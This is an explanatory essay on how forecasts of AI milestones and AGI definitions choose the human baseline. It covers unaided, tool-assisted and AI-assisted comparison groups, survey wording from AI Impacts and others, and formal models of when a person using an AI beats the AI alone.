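# Measuring AI milestones against humans who use tools and AI

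## What it means to compare AI with assisted humans

In forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a stated level of AI ability or effect whose arrival date people try to predict, such as AI that diagnoses illness as well as a doctor or AI that can do most office work. Milestones like these compare AI with people, so each has a comparison class, stated or not. A comparison class is a group of people together with the conditions under which they work. A doctor taking an exam unaided, the same doctor using a search engine, and the same doctor using a chatbot belong to different comparison classes, and an AI system may overtake one years before another.

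*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) compared eleven radiologists and an AI model on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the feature being assessed, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the model's support. The model scored 0.824 alone and 0.841 with the radiologists' support. These results support both the claim that AI beats radiologists and the claim that AI does better with a radiologist's help, although the second margin is under two percentage points and the study is small.

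Published comparisons do not always make it easy to find the conditions under which the humans worked. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares people with AI on several tests and lists diagnosing case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* among those where AI has crossed "the expert baseline". According to the note under the chart, the experts were generalist physicians without search, and the figures come from the AI vendor's own preprint. The chart has no figure for specialists with a literature database, who would be harder to beat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access or biological design software. It does so because people with too little time, equipment or incentive produce an artificially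 low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The same mistake makes AI appear to reach ability milestones earlier than it does.

### Four baselines and the question each answers

An unaided baseline records how well people do without software, search or AI. Comparing an AI system with this baseline tests whether it matches what a trained person can do from memory and reasoning. The baseline stays fairly stable because human memory changes much more slowly than software and AI tools do, but hardly anyone works without such tools. If a system outscored every doctor in a closed-book exam, the result would show a good deal about its medical knowledge but little about whether a clinic could do without doctors.

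A tool-assisted baseline allows ordinary software and web search but no AI assistant. An employer can use it to judge whether an AI system could take over a job as people did it before AI assistants arrived. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians that included this condition. The physicians wrote management plans for cases adapted from real requests for advice that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource at all. Specialists had rated the possible actions in every case, and a plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful ones.

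Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the conventional one, but assisted physicians still scored below the leading AI models working alone. The AI outperforms physicians by a wide margin if the conventional condition is the human standard, but that way of practising is disappearing. According to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues, 66% of American physicians already use language models.

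An employer who considers a new system in 2026 will compare it with staff who already have last year's, so a baseline of people who use an earlier AI shows whether the new system could replace a worker as work is now done. A forecaster can let this baseline improve along with the tools, which makes it a rising baseline, or fix it at the tools of a stated year, which makes it a frozen baseline. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous, used a frozen baseline for some of its thresholds.

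Finally, the people may have access to the same AI system that is being tested. A better AI does not automatically outperform them, because they get every improvement too. The comparison therefore measures whether people still add anything to what the AI can do alone.

*HeartAgent* (2026) describes an AI system for diagnosis in cardiology, which its developers compared with two cardiologists on 100 clinical notes. The system included the right diagnosis in its first three suggestions 59.7% of the time, and the cardiologists, who gave a joint answer, did so 65.0% of the time. With the system's help, the cardiologists did about 12 points better than without it. However, two doctors are a very small panel, and the system ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model that newer ones have surpassed.

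But the type of baseline depends on the model under test as well as on the tools the humans used, so a new model release can change it without anyone repeating the human trials. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices against contracts. With the same test software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.9% and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7%. If engineers attempted those tasks with help from Opus 4.8, their results would be a baseline of people using the system under test when compared with Opus 4.8, but a baseline of people assisted by an earlier AI when compared with Opus 5.

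The assisted physicians in Wu and colleagues' study scored below the leading models alone, but they may still have had something to contribute. They left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. The researchers calculated that physicians who had adopted every recommendation from the assistant would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This calculation calls for caution because nobody observed such a team, and because the scoring penalises omissions, so merging two lists of sensible actions was likely to help. Still, it helps show whether people know something the AI lacks, even when the team fails to use that knowledge, which a single team score cannot show.

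Results also depend on whether the human or the AI makes the final decision. In the brain tumour study, both kinds of team combined the same radiologists with the same model, but their results differed by almost ten points depending on which supported the other. The amount of effort on each side matters too. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, object that evaluations commonly test AI without humans, and propose "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly. The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a team of human and computer that acts as one player. In presenting the proposal, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats the computing budget as capital and minutes of human time as labour, and wants results to show the trade-off between them. It also acknowledges that human studies are slow, expensive and harder to reproduce than automated tests. This is probably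 part of why unaided and tool-assisted baselines remain so common, since researchers can collect them once and reuse them for years.

### Where "unaided" begins

It is hard to list everything that counts as an aid. Most people would call someone unaided who does long multiplication with a pencil, yet the paper holds intermediate figures that the person would otherwise have to remember. Books and schooling raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing how near AI has come to general human ability, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real situations call on abilities that people typically hone through formal schooling. That is sensible, but it counts a dozen years of teaching as part of the person. Earlier training with software is even harder to classify. An engineer who learned the trade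 with a simulation program and now has to work without it differs from one who never had it. The first may have better intuitions from running simulations, or may never have practised the calculations by hand.

*TasteVal (2026)* tests whether AI systems have good judgement about which experiments to run, and compares them with 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. The organisers paid each researcher to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. During the task, the researchers had the same AI coder as the systems under test, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This suits a test of judgement, but it would be misleading to call the researchers simply "assisted" or "unassisted".

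In a well-known philosophy paper, *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that no boundary at the skull could settle such cases. They imagine three people who must decide whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. One rotates the shape in her head, another can press a button that rotates it on the screen, and a third, in some future, has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button would. The implant seems to be part of the third person's thinking. Since the button does the same job by the same steps, they argue, it should not matter that it lies outside the head. Their principle is that if a part of the world works as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Players of the computer game Tetris do rotate pieces on the screen to see whether they fit, and Clark and Chalmers cite an estimate of about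 300 milliseconds for doing it by button, against about 1,000 in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. The notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. The philosopher Gertler considers this step more contentious than the claim that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her cognitive processing.

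If one accepts all this, an unaided human is missing part of her mind. For two reasons, though, the paper does not support the conclusion that only assisted baselines are fair.

Clark and Chalmers see some merit in the objection that real cognition must be portable, a "Naked Mind" that a person can bring to any task in any surroundings. They write that the brain's package of portable resources is "of interest in its own right". A researcher can therefore accept their extended mind thesis and still measure people without tools, provided she says that she is measuring this package.

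The other reason is that not every tool qualifies as part of the user's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily access its contents, and automatically endorses what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers regard a further condition, that he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, as arguable. In 1998 they wrote that "The Internet is likely to fail on multiple counts", unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. An AI assistant is easier to consult than the web of 1998, and their paper allows that a secretary or a collaborator might hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance. But the physicians with GPT-5.4 did not rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Some never used it, those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges, and many left good advice out of their plans. For them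 the AI was closer to a colleague they could consult than to a part of memory. The theory might count the same assistant as part of one user's mind but not another's, so it is hard to base a standard for a whole group on it.

### Licklider's interim and Vinge's chess teams

The idea of judging a person and a machine together predates all of these tests. The American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider developed it in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), where he distinguished a close partnership of human and computer from two arrangements that already existed. In the "mechanically extended man", the person supplied the initiative and direction, and the machine only extended the person's arm or eye. In "humanly extended machines", the operators mainly did the work that had proved infeasible to automate. The brain tumour model that drew on radiologists looks rather like a humanly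 extended machine.

J. C. R. Licklider had modest evidence for his proposed partnership between people and computers. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample. From this he proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work, and he expected the pair to perform intellectual operations much more effectively than a person alone.

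Licklider was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He took its length from an estimate by a study group on Air Force research that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". The interim he had in mind ends, task by task, when a person with the AI no longer does better than the AI alone. Only a baseline of people using the same AI can detect that milestone.

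In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would emerge and that a break in history would follow. He thought better links between people and computers, which he called Intelligence Amplification, might be a much easier way to reach it than the AI project most people imagined, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence", though he offered no trial to support this. If he was right, written tests of that time could not have compared AI with assisted people, because the assisted people would already have been scoring the maximum.

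He recommended a project to "allow human/computer teams at chess tournaments". Programs could already beat almost all human players, he noted, but he asked how much work had gone into how a human might use that power "to get something even better". He hoped such events would do for Intelligence Amplification what admitting computers to tournaments had done for AI. Organisers later held them, and the humans contributed less to the results as the programs improved.

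Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast covered every route to it, including computer interfaces so intimate that one could reasonably consider their users superhumanly intelligent. So a sufficiently capable team of person and computer would have met his milestone, even if no AI could yet match that team on its own.

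## What survey questions and AGI definitions say about tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly as wide a range of things as a person can. Survey organisers, companies and researchers have worded this milestone in many ways. They usually say something about what help the machine may have, but seldom about what help the people it is compared with may have.

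### The AI Impacts question

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which the organisers asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive. They defined its arrival as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

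The word "unaided" applies to the machines. It presumably means without human help, so a machine that runs a statistics program or searches the web would still qualify, though a strict reader might rule out the search. The workers are not described as unaided. "Worker" suggests someone with the usual equipment for the job, so the wording fits both a 2016 worker with office software and a search engine and a 2026 worker, who often has an AI assistant as well.

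AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the question with three instructions. Respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints the reminder shown to 2016 respondents, which already included the first two. None of the three instructions is about the workers' tools, so respondents each had to choose their own comparison class, probably without noticing.

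AI Impacts asked other respondents a second version of the question. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" arrives when this is true of every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast from the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. A gap remained in the 2024 round, where the dates were 2042 and 2098 according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio.

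Grace and her co-authors found this surprising, because occupations seem to consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task should be close to doing every job. They could not explain the gap, but suggested, among other things, that respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have read the occupation question as being about adoption despite the instruction. Both questions describe unaided machines, and neither specifies what tools the workers have, so the missing tools cannot explain the gap by themselves. This is a guess, but people asked about surgeons and truck drivers may picture them fully equipped, while people asked about "every task" may picture a person working unaided.

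The survey also covers 39 narrower tasks, and the organisers worded some of them in ways that partly avoid the difficulty. One is writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new song by a popular musician. The musician's song is itself made with a studio, producers and software, so the comparison includes whatever tools musicians use. Another, as Grace and colleagues summarise it, is to prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today". The word "today" fixes the baseline, so the milestone does not move if mathematicians with AI assistants raise the standard of the journals. The baseline is fixed only within one round of the survey, however, because "today" moves forward whenever the organisers reuse the question. The task of researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper has no date in the summary, and what counts as high quality may well rise as researchers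 use AI to produce such papers.

### How AGI definitions describe the people

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers before the AI Impacts series began, in a study now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This standard is lower than the AI Impacts one because it covers most professions instead of every task and requires the machine only to match a typical person. They did not call the machine unaided and, like the AI Impacts surveys, did not specify what tools the people use.

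OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" means that the machine has to work without people steering it, though it may presumably use any software. The definition doesn't specify what tools the humans may use. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes it to mean that for almost any job you would prefer to hire an AI over a human. An employer who hires a person gets what that person can do with the office's computers, which in 2026 often run an AI assistant. On Todd's reading, then, the humans in the charter are today's assisted workers, and the standard rises when their tools improve. But a reader who wants to know whether machines can do the work that people used to do by themselves can take the same definition to mean unassisted humans.

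"Levels of AGI" (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, divides the milestone into steps. As Todd summarises them, an AI is "competent" when it beats the median skilled human over a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile and superintelligent when it beats everyone. Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers do not hire at random. His summary does not mention tools, and this omission makes the percentiles hard to interpret. If some accountants use an AI assistant and others do not, an accountant may be at the 90th percentile because she is good at accounting or because she has better software. The AI's rank then depends on the group's mixture of skill and equipment, which changes every year.

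Some definitions don't refer to humans. In 2007, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, whom Todd also cites, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This suits a theory, but it sets no threshold, so forecasters have no date to predict. Todd concedes that any line is ultimately arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is a natural place to draw it. Drawing it there again requires a comparison class.

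*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer to settling the conditions. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It divides these into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and speed, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model scored, got 57%.

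The choice of tests largely determines the conditions under which people are measured. Psychological tests typically restrict outside tools, since a test of how quickly somebody adds numbers would be pointless with a calculator. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to the machine. They object to relying solely on general tasks, which a system might solve through "compensatory strategies", and want to test for the underlying ability. A model that looked up a historical date instead of recalling it would presumably be using such a strategy.

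They also explain why they do not set a more demanding human standard. Their standard is a single educated person, without the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, and they describe it as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A web search gives one adult access to much of that combined knowledge, so allowing a search engine would have moved them partway towards the standard they wanted to avoid. Their definition thus implies an unaided baseline, with good reason. However, a score of 100% would not show that an employer could do without human workers, and they acknowledge this by leaving economic measurement to other work.

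Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, has the most explicit rule about tools. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. It then places the system on the distribution of human scores for each of ten mental faculties. The researchers regard scoring above the median on all ten as a sign that the system would do well in many real situations.

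They adopted this rule because they decided to test whole systems. A modern AI product consists of a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and outsiders often cannot separate the two. One drawback, the researchers say, is that a model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also note that a test of memory for historical events measures searching if the system can search the internet. They leave such cases to the designers of each test, but say that people in the human sample should at least have the tools that the AI is expected to use.

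This is fair to both sides, but it makes the comparison class depend on the product under test. The human sample works unaided when the model has no tools, and has web search when the product does. The researchers note that some systems can call on other AI systems, so their rule, taken literally, would give the human sample an AI assistant as well. Two products at the 60th percentile might have outperformed people with quite different tools, and somebody would have to collect the human results again for each new set of tools. The researchers do not discuss whether people should also have the system under test, and an equal-tools rule does not settle it.

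| Definition | People to match | What the AI may use | What the people may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers, on every task or in every occupation | "Unaided", probably meaning no human help | Not stated |
| HLMI in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | A typical human, in most professions | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter, as Todd quotes it | Humans, at most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous", so no steering by people | Not stated |
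| "Levels of AGI", as Todd summarises it | Skilled humans, by percentile | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | The tests aim at the underlying ability and not at ways round it | Implied by the tests: normally no tools |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | Whatever belongs to the system | The same tools as the system |

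The nouns in the second column give some guidance where the last column is empty. "Workers" and "professions" suggest people with workplace equipment, while "a well-educated adult" sounds more like someone taking an exam without it. These are only associations, and careful readers can have different ones. An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks other than those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% of respondents thought such a system already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups may disagree about what AI can do, and they may also have imagined well-trained people with different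 tools. The poll is small, and its results cannot separate the two explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) also leaves open whether the professionals being compared with AI use AI themselves. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Those panelists will judge for themselves what a 90th-percentile professional is then. If they work among people with excellent AI assistants, they may well set a higher bar than the people who answered in 2026 had in mind.

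The institute had used this kind of wording before, and it is easy to misreport. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier report had presented one such result as an ordinary probability. The institute corrected it after criticism. In the revised wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say, by 2030, that the state of AI is closest to a scenario of rapid progress. This is a forecast of what other panelists will say, so the forecaster has to guess both how good AI will be and which humans they will compare it with.

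### One definition, two sets of workers

Under the AI Impacts definition, the date of HLMI can depend on which tools the human workers have. Let *m(i, t)* be how well the best machine does task *i* in year *t*, and let *h(i, s)* be how well workers do it with the tools of year *s*. If "human workers" means the workers of 2016, HLMI arrives in the first year in which *m(i, t)* is greater than *h(i, 2016)* for every task. If it means the workers of the day, *m(i, t)* has to exceed *h(i, t)* for every task. Workers can generally ignore a tool that does not help them, so *h(i, t)* should not fall below *h(i, 2016)* unless people lose skills by relying on their tools. On that assumption, the reading with 2016 workers never gives the later date.

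The HeartAgent study gives an idea of the size of the difference for one task. Its two cardiologists working alone can stand for the workers of 2016, and the same two working with the system's help can stand for today's. The system alone scored a little over five points below the unaided cardiologists and about 17 below the aided ones. A successor that scored ten points higher would count as better than human workers if the definition means those of 2016, but worse if it means today's. The figures are rough, and the help came from the system under test, but one would expect the aided cardiologists to score higher than the unaided ones.

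HLMI also requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers, and tools can change what human work costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst who costs $50 an hour took ten hours to write a market report in 2016, and now takes four hours with an AI assistant that adds $10. The cost of the report has fallen from $500 to $210. A machine that produces a better report for $300 without any help would have beaten the analyst on quality and price in 2016, but it does not meet the HLMI standard on this task today because the analyst is now cheaper.

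Because the definition demands every task, the date depends only on the last task that machines master. If assistants are little use to people for that task, the two readings give nearly the same year. Respondents to the 2023 survey put the installation of electrical wiring in a new home 17 years away, and an electrician's tools may not change much in that time. But when AI Impacts asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in the sciences and 56 among healthcare practitioners. People in these fields already make heavy use of AI, so if the respondents were right about which jobs go last, the workers' tools make a great deal of difference to the date.

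For definitions with "most" in them, like OpenAI's, the date AI reaches the milestone depends on jobs of middling difficulty, not the hardest ones. An assistant that improved the output of office workers generally could delay the milestone by years without affecting the hardest jobs.

If workers can use the machine they are being compared with, they can copy its answer to a task and do exactly as well. The machine would still be cheaper but never better, so HLMI as written would never arrive for that task, however capable the machine became. This can hardly have been the intended meaning. The definition makes sense only if the workers' tools are less capable than the machine, and respondents had no instruction about how much less capable to assume they were.

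### Whether to leave the tools out

The short wording has several advantages. Grace and her co-authors observe that the framing of a question can greatly influence the answer, and that this seems more likely for complex questions. Adding a clause about software, search and assistants would make their question more complex. Respondents were also asked about the probability of HLMI 40 years ahead, and nobody can list the tools that accountants will have by then. "Human workers" avoids the need for a list because it applies to whoever is doing the work at the time, and those are the people an employer would be thinking of replacing. Keeping the 2016 wording also lets AI Impacts compare its rounds, and a new definition would have interrupted the series just as the forecasts began to shift. According to Portfolio, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047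 in 2023 and 2042 in the 2024 round.

Other effects of wording may also be larger than the effect of saying whether the worker has tools such as a search engine. In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, even though both groups had the same definition.

But the identical wording that makes the series convenient also makes it hard to interpret, because it can hide a change in which workers respondents had in mind. Respondents in 2016 who pictured the workers around them pictured people without AI assistants, while many in December 2024 would have pictured people with them. If so, the later group set a higher bar and still gave an earlier date, and the fall of 19 years understates how much more they expected of machines. If both groups imagined the workers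 of the arrival year, no such correction is needed. The published dates cannot show which workers respondents imagined.

A reader who commented on Todd's essay rejected any definition relative to human ability. The reader argued that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed, and that the choice of these seems arbitrary. An expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. These differences are large, but the choice need not be arbitrary. Hendrycks and his co-authors had a reason to consider a single mind without aids, and an employer has an equally good reason to consider a worker with them. The choice becomes arbitrary when nobody specifies the tools and time, and each respondent assumes different ones.

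Keeping the question short is not much of a reason to leave out the tools. "Human workers with the tools in ordinary use today" adds seven words, and AI Impacts already put a date into the mathematicians' task. OpenAI likewise tied some of its danger thresholds to the tools of a stated year. AI Impacts already gives random groups of respondents different versions of the same question, and in 2023 it did so with a new version of its question on human extinction that included a time limit. To test how much the omission matters, it could ask half of the respondents about workers with today's tools and half about workers with the tools of the year the milestone is reached. If both halves gave the same dates, the short wording would be harmless.

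## When AI alone beats a person using the same AI

People who use the same AI they are compared with can copy its answers, so they can fall behind it only by replacing right answers with wrong ones, taking longer, or costing more than they add. This deferral argument implies that even a mediocre AI can outscore its users if they reject its answers when it is right. The result therefore depends on both how good the AI is and how well its users judge its answers.

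### When an override helps

Suppose an AI answers questions that each have one right answer, and gets a share *a* of them right. Its user overrides a share *v* of the answers and accepts the rest. Of the answers she overrides, a share *w* were wrong, and she corrects a wrong answer with probability *c*. If she overrides a right answer, the team gets the question wrong. Her overrides therefore add *vwc* to the team's accuracy and subtract *v(1 − w)*, for a total of *a + v(wc − (1 − w))*.

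Suppose a person using an AI overrides some of its answers. If *w* is the share of her overrides that fall on wrong answers, and *c* is the share of those wrong answers she corrects, she and the AI together beat the AI alone when *wc* is greater than *1 − w*, which means *w* must exceed *1/(1 + c)*. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, so *c* is 1 and more than half of her overrides must fall on wrong answers. If she corrects only a quarter of the wrong answers she overrides, more than four in five of her overrides must fall on wrong answers.

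Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a user overrides 10% of its answers and repairs 80% of the errors she catches. Her overrides help if more than about 56% of the answers she overrides are wrong. Over 1,000 questions she overrides 100. If 70 of those were wrong, she repairs 56 and spoils 30, and the team scores 92.6%. If only 40 were wrong, she repairs 32 and spoils 60, and the team scores 87.2%. That is worse than the AI alone, even though she finds errors at four times the 10% rate she would get by picking answers at random.

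If the AI improves to 99% and she still overrides one answer in ten, she overrides 100 answers in every 1,000, but only ten are wrong, so *w* cannot exceed 0.1. At best she overrides all ten, corrects eight and spoils 90 right answers, which leaves the team at 90.8%. To have any chance of helping, she would have to override fewer than 18 answers in 1,000.

A sensible user would presumably intervene less as the AI improved, but she might still lower its score. Suppose she overrides 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, and still fixes 80% of the errors she catches. If the AI alone scores 90%, she raises the score to 92.1%. If it scores 99%, she intervenes less than half as often, because there are fewer errors to catch, but she lowers the score to 96.5%. In both cases she is 20 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. To improve the score, that ratio must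 exceed about 11 for the 90% system and about 124 for the 99% system. Even if she overrode every wrong answer and no right ones, she would add only 8 points to the 90% system's score and 0.8 to the 99% system's.

This model counts every mistake as equally bad, but a doctor who introduces several harmless errors while catching a fatal one may be doing her job well. It also assumes that each question has a single right answer, so a user can only replace the AI's answer. In Wu and colleagues' study, however, physicians could have added the AI's recommendations to their own. Users can also contribute before the AI answers, by asking a better question or supplying facts it does not have. On the other hand, the questions an AI gets wrong are probably often hard for its users too, so *c* may fall as the AI improves and only the hardest errors remain.

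The comparison also leaves out time and money. The user who raised accuracy from 90% to 92.6% added 2.6 right answers per 100 questions. If a right answer is worth $100 to her employer and a wrong one nothing, her checking is worth $2.60 a question. An employer who pays more than that per question for her time would do better to let the AI work alone, even though the team is more accurate.

### When a team can beat both of its members

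Researchers speak of complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out some of the conditions for it. They sort cases into kinds, so that the person's average error is constant within each kind, and so is the AI's. They assume that the team's average error, or loss, on a kind of case depends only on the person's and the AI's losses on that kind. They also assume that it lies somewhere between those two losses, as if the person took a weighted average of her own judgement and the AI's.

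They illustrate this with an invented example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade on average and the AI by 0.5. The patient records are of two equally common kinds. The table shows the losses and the weight the doctors give their own judgement in three versions of the example.

| Version | Kind of record | Doctor alone | AI alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor using the AI |
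|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the wrong places | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the right places | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| The same trust, with strengths further apart | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Doctors who rely on themselves where the AI is better, and on the AI where they are better, have an average loss of 0.79, which is worse than either alone. When they place their trust better, their loss falls to 0.53, still no better than the AI alone. They beat the AI, with a loss of 0.45, only when their strengths and the AI's differ more, even though the average loss of each working alone stays the same.

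Donahue and colleagues prove from the two assumptions that complementarity is impossible if the AI is at least as good as the person on every kind of case. It is also impossible if the person gives her own judgement the same weight for every kind of case, as she might if she knew nothing about where the AI tends to fail.

They also give an exact condition for the team to beat the AI when the AI is better on average. Let *H* be the person's average loss and *A* the AI's. The team beats the AI only if *H − A*, multiplied by the average weight the person gives herself, is smaller than the covariance between that weight and the AI's relative weakness. The AI's relative weakness on a kind of case is how much further it is above its usual loss than the person is above hers. In the last version of the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the covariance is 0.175, so the team's gain over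 the AI is the difference, 0.05. In the middle version the covariance is only 0.1, so the team falls 0.025 short. As the AI improves relative to the person, *H − A* grows, and people have to get better at spotting the AI's weak points to keep contributing.

So an AI that beats people by a wide margin on average may still benefit from their help, if they do better on some kinds of case and can recognise those cases. But the proof that people add nothing to an AI that is better on every kind of case depends on the second assumption, which rules out a team producing something neither member would have produced alone, such as a treatment plan that merges two incomplete lists. That assumption seems reasonable for grading a scan, but much less so for writing software or planning research.

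Complementarity can also leave some patients worse off. The team can beat the AI on average only if the doctor alone beats the AI on some kind of case, and under the second assumption the team can't do better than the doctor on that kind of case. In the last version of the example, the team's loss on the second kind of record is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the doctor alone.

Knowing how confident the person and the AI each are does not guarantee that they will decide well together. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider yes-or-no questions on which each member of a team gives a probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a decision. They assume that every member is calibrated, so of the cases to which a member gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out to be positive. They prove that any such rule will, in some situations,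 do worse than the least accurate member, unless it essentially always follows the same member. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whoever is more confident.

An invented example shows how a doctor and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone. They assess 35 patients. Both give a 90% chance of illness to the same 27, who are all ill. Three healthy patients get 90% from the doctor and 40% from the AI, and three other healthy patients get the reverse. Both give 40% to the last two, who are ill. Each is perfectly calibrated, since 27 of the 30 patients who got 90% are ill and so are two of the five who got 40%. Each alone classifies 30 of the 35 correctly. But a team that always trusts the more confident member calls all six disputed patients ill and gets only 27 right.

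The rule fails because a prediction of 90% is right nine times in ten overall, but not when the other member disagrees. A team with records of earlier disagreements would know that such patients tend to be healthy, and could get 33 right. Peng and colleagues regard such records, which include both members' predictions and the outcomes, as one of two general solutions. The other is independence. If several people judge a case independently, and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. But a team can't assume independence when the person has already seen the AI's answer, or when both learned from much the same books. The records are also expensive to collect, and a team may have to start again when the AI is updated, because the new version may make mistakes on different cases.

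The one safe kind of collaboration in this setting is for one member to make the decisions and the other to override only when completely certain. The team then cannot do worse than the member in charge. In the override model, *w* and *c* are both 1 in this case. A calibrated member is always right when completely certain, but real people are sometimes certain and wrong, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

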